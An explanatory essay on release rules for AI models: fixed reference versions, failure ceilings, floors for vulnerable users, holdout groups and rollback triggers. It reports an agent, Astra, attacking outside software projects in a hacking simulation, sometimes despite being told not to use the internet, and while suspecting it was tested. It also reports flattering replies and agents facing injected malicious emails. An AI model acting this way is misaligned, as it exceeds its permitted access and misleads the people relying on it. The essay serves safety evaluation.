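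### Why the reference version has to stay fixed

A margin doesn't limit gradual change if the developer always compares each new version with the one before it. Five updates in a row could each worsen a disposition by 0.05 SD, just inside the margin, and all five would pass.

| Updates | Total worsening | Replies beyond 3 SD, per million | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,350 | 1.00 |
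| 1 | 0.05 SD | 1,589 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.10 SD | 1,866 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.15 SD | 2,186 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.20 SD | 2,555 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.25 SD | 2,980 | 2.21 |

Each update increases the number of extreme replies by less than 20%, but the fifth version produces more than twice as many as the original. GPT-4o had five major updates in a year, so that much drift could easily build up between one model and the next. The changes may not cancel out, because people tend to prefer agreeable replies and developers train models on those preferences. If the developer had compared every update with the original, the second update would have failed.

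A fixed baseline lets a developer release a model that has lost earlier improvements, as long as it still meets the baseline. OpenAI published self-harm scores for five successive versions of ChatGPT's everyday model.

| Version | Acceptable messages | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% | 3.3% |
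| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% | 9.9% |

The August version had three times as many failures as the June version but a third fewer than the May version. With GPT-5.3 as a permanent reference, the August version would have passed easily. The developer should replace the reference for a measure when a new version proves clearly better on it, and never replace it with a worse one. Under this rule, the June version would have become the reference for self-harm, and the August version would have failed.

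The highest of several scores is usually partly luck, so a later version could fail just because its predecessor was lucky. To avoid this, the developer should rerun the reference version on new questions whenever it tests a candidate.

Comparing a new model with an old one requires an exact copy of the old weights and system prompt. OpenAI warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and questions change. Its comparison scores also come from the latest versions of earlier models, which may differ from the versions it first released. If a developer identifies the reference model only by name, the reference can change along with the policies, graders and questions.

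### A ceiling on severe failures

A non-inferiority margin is a poor rule for severe failures because a model can pass by being no worse than a dangerous one. For these failures, a developer needs an absolute ceiling, and the highest failure rate consistent with the test results must fall below it. OpenAI tried to mislead dots, its always-on agents, in 151 tasks and saw no misaligned behavior. By the rule of three, the true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 2%. To meet a ceiling of one in 10,000, an agent would need 30,000 tasks without a failure.

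The strength of a result also depends on what counts as one test. In another of OpenAI's tests, dots received 16,600 malicious emails and none of the attacks succeeded. If each email counts as a separate test, the result rules out success rates above about one in 5,500. But the emails arrived in 100 long runs, and an agent that treats one email as suspicious may treat the rest of that run the same way. If each run counts as one test, an attack could still succeed in as many as 3% of runs.

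The ceiling should apply to the model and its safeguards together, under realistic conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited using it. Taken alone, even the second rate would exceed any sensible ceiling. But Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this affected the results. The tests also did not show how much OpenAI's monitoring would have prevented.

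No feasible number of tests can show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, so the developer has to argue from what the model can do and what its safeguards would stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. A release rule could still require a written argument and let someone outside the team reject it.

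### A floor for vulnerable users

Messages from people in crisis are such a small share of the total that worse replies to them barely lower an assistant's average score. If 0.05% of messages come from conversations about suicide or self-harm, and the share of acceptable replies to them falls from 97% to 90%, the average across all messages falls by 0.0035 percentage points. The developer should therefore set a separate minimum score for these conversations and block any release that falls below it, even if the assistant improves elsewhere.

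A minimum score of 95% on OpenAI's simulated self-harm conversations would have allowed the June version and blocked the August one. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, since the simulations are harder than real use and clinicians often disagree about which replies are acceptable. But a company would do better to set an imperfect threshold in advance than to decide after seeing the score, when people have already planned a launch.

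Scores should also cover teenagers and other groups separately. On tests that use stricter standards for users under 18, the August model's share of acceptable replies about eating disorders rose from 63.5% to 80.8%, while its score for emotional reliance hardly changed. An average of the two would have shown an improvement but hidden how many replies about eating disorders were still unacceptable.

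### Holdout groups after release

Some harms appear only after weeks of real use. The developer can find them by keeping a holdout group of users on the old version. If OpenAI held back 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the group would send about 300 million messages a week, including around 150,000 from conversations about suicide or self-harm. If 4 in 1,000 replies to those messages were bad, the company could detect a rise of about a fifth in that rate within about a week.

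A holdout group lasts longer than the usual A/B test, so the company could ask people in both groups a month later whether they had followed the assistant's advice and whether they regretted it. For the first eight weeks, an effect that fades can look much like one that accumulates, so a small part of the holdout group should stay on the reference version for about a year. This would also reveal drift across several releases.

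Keeping people on an old model for a year deprives them of improvements. One solution is to recruit volunteers who would accept either version and randomly assign each of them to one. Volunteers differ from other users, but the comparison remains fair. When a new version fixes a known danger, such as bad replies to suicidal users, everyone should get that fix.

The comparison will also miss some effects. If one friend has the new version and the other has the old one, the new version can affect how a quarrel between them ends for both of them, which makes the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

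### A trigger for restoring the old version

A rollback trigger is a result, chosen before the release, that requires the company to restore the previous version unless a named person gives a written reason not to. Without one, staff have to argue about whether the evidence justifies a rollback while millions of people use the faulty version.

The trigger must allow for chance variation. A company that checks 20 measures every day makes 7,300 comparisons a year. If it acts only when a measure worsens by more than 3.6 standard errors, it can expect about one false alarm a year. Even this strict threshold can catch small changes quickly. If the company grades 100,000 random replies a day from each group, 3.6 standard errors is only 0.016 SD, so a worsening of 0.05 SD would almost certainly set off the trigger on the first day.

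Complaints would make a much worse trigger, because they worked in April 2025 only when the flattery was obvious.

One confirmed severe failure can be enough to block a release. While it investigates, the company may be able to remove one ability, such as write access to hospital records, and leave the rest of the assistant running. It can also act in stages, as OpenAI did when it changed the system prompt on Sunday and the weights on Monday.

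The five criteria might look like this, with limits that are only examples.

| Criterion | Limit | If the version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average disposition | Less than 0.05 SD worse than the reference, or 0.02 SD for medical advice | Do not release |
| Severe failures | Below one in 10,000 relevant tasks, with a safety case for catastrophes | Do not release, or remove the ability |
| Vulnerable users | At least 95% acceptable replies, and no clear fall from the reference | Keep the old version for these conversations |
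| Holdout group | 1% of users for eight weeks, and some volunteers for a year | Investigate |
| Rollback trigger | More than 3.6 standard errors worse than the holdout group | Restore the old version |

The margin mainly serves people who want to get the average right, the ceiling serves those who put severe failures first, and the floor serves those who want to protect vulnerable users. All three groups can support using these criteria together without agreeing on how many small harms equal a grave one, because a release must pass each criterion separately. They would still disagree about how strict each limit should be.

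### The cost of delay

Blocking a release can also harm users. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced on OpenAI's three sets of difficult questions, which included medical, legal and financial ones. If OpenAI had held it back to fix the self-harm replies, subscribers would have kept using a model that made more errors on such questions.

The company could have avoided most of that downside by releasing the new model and sending conversations about self-harm to the June version until the new one reached the required minimum. It has been able to move sensitive conversations between models since 2025. Moving those conversations would not have protected people whose distress the software missed, so the company would still have had to fix the new model.

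Rules can also block good versions by accident. If a version that is no worse has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Using about 16,500 replies per version for each measure, instead of 6,300, raises that chance to 90%. At 2 cents a reply, all 20 tests would cost about $13,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A developer should worry more about the weeks its staff would spend on real failures, which is a good reason to set margins only for dispositions that plausibly cause harm.

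Sometimes a version will fail one criterion and still be worth releasing. The developer could allow exceptions if it publishes the failed result, its reason and a date for fixing the problem. OpenAI did part of this in August by disclosing the self-harm regression, but it set no date.

### Users who have adapted

Restoring an old version can also hurt people who have grown used to the new one, as the protests over the loss of GPT-4o suggest. The rollback in April 2025 came after only four days, so hardly anyone could have become attached to the new behavior.

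One reason to have rollback triggers that act quickly is that a company can restore the old version with little disruption in the first few weeks. After several months, it should announce the change, phase it in, and perhaps let people keep the familiar version temporarily. Offering that version is harder to defend when it is the harmful one. The people who most miss a flattering assistant may include people it was harming, so the company would need to help them through the change as well as correct the model.

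### What user approval can show

OpenAI relied on users' approval twice in April 2025, first as a reward in training and then in the A/B test. Both could favor flattering replies, so the test gave little independent evidence that the training had gone well.

A sensible rule is to let low user approval block a release but never let high approval make up for a failure on another test. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users' reactions helped reveal the April problem. Approval also becomes more informative with time, because a user who still thinks the advice was good a month later has had a chance to see how it turned out, although someone who has adopted a false belief may stay satisfied. In its first account of the April episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

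### Who decides what the average should be

A company that sets a margin on disposition is deciding how agreeable or warm an assistant should be for more than a billion people, but it already makes that decision whenever it trains a model, whether or not it measures the result. The margin does add a bias toward the reference version. If that version is too flattering, a series of later versions that are no worse will all be too flattering as well. The company should therefore also compare the reference version with an outside standard, such as how often careful human advisers endorse the same plans.

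The objection is strongest for traits such as warmth, humor and bluntness, where people disagree about which direction is better. For these, a developer could offer a choice of personalities, require each one to meet the same ceiling and floor, and announce large changes in either direction without blocking them. But hardly anyone wants an assistant to confirm a delusion or agree that a dangerous symptom is harmless, so a developer can reasonably block a version that does these things more often.

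In 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behavior. Publishing the reference version's scores and the margins before each release would give people something specific to comment on. They could then object to a new default before it reached them, which GPT-4o's users could not do in April 2025.
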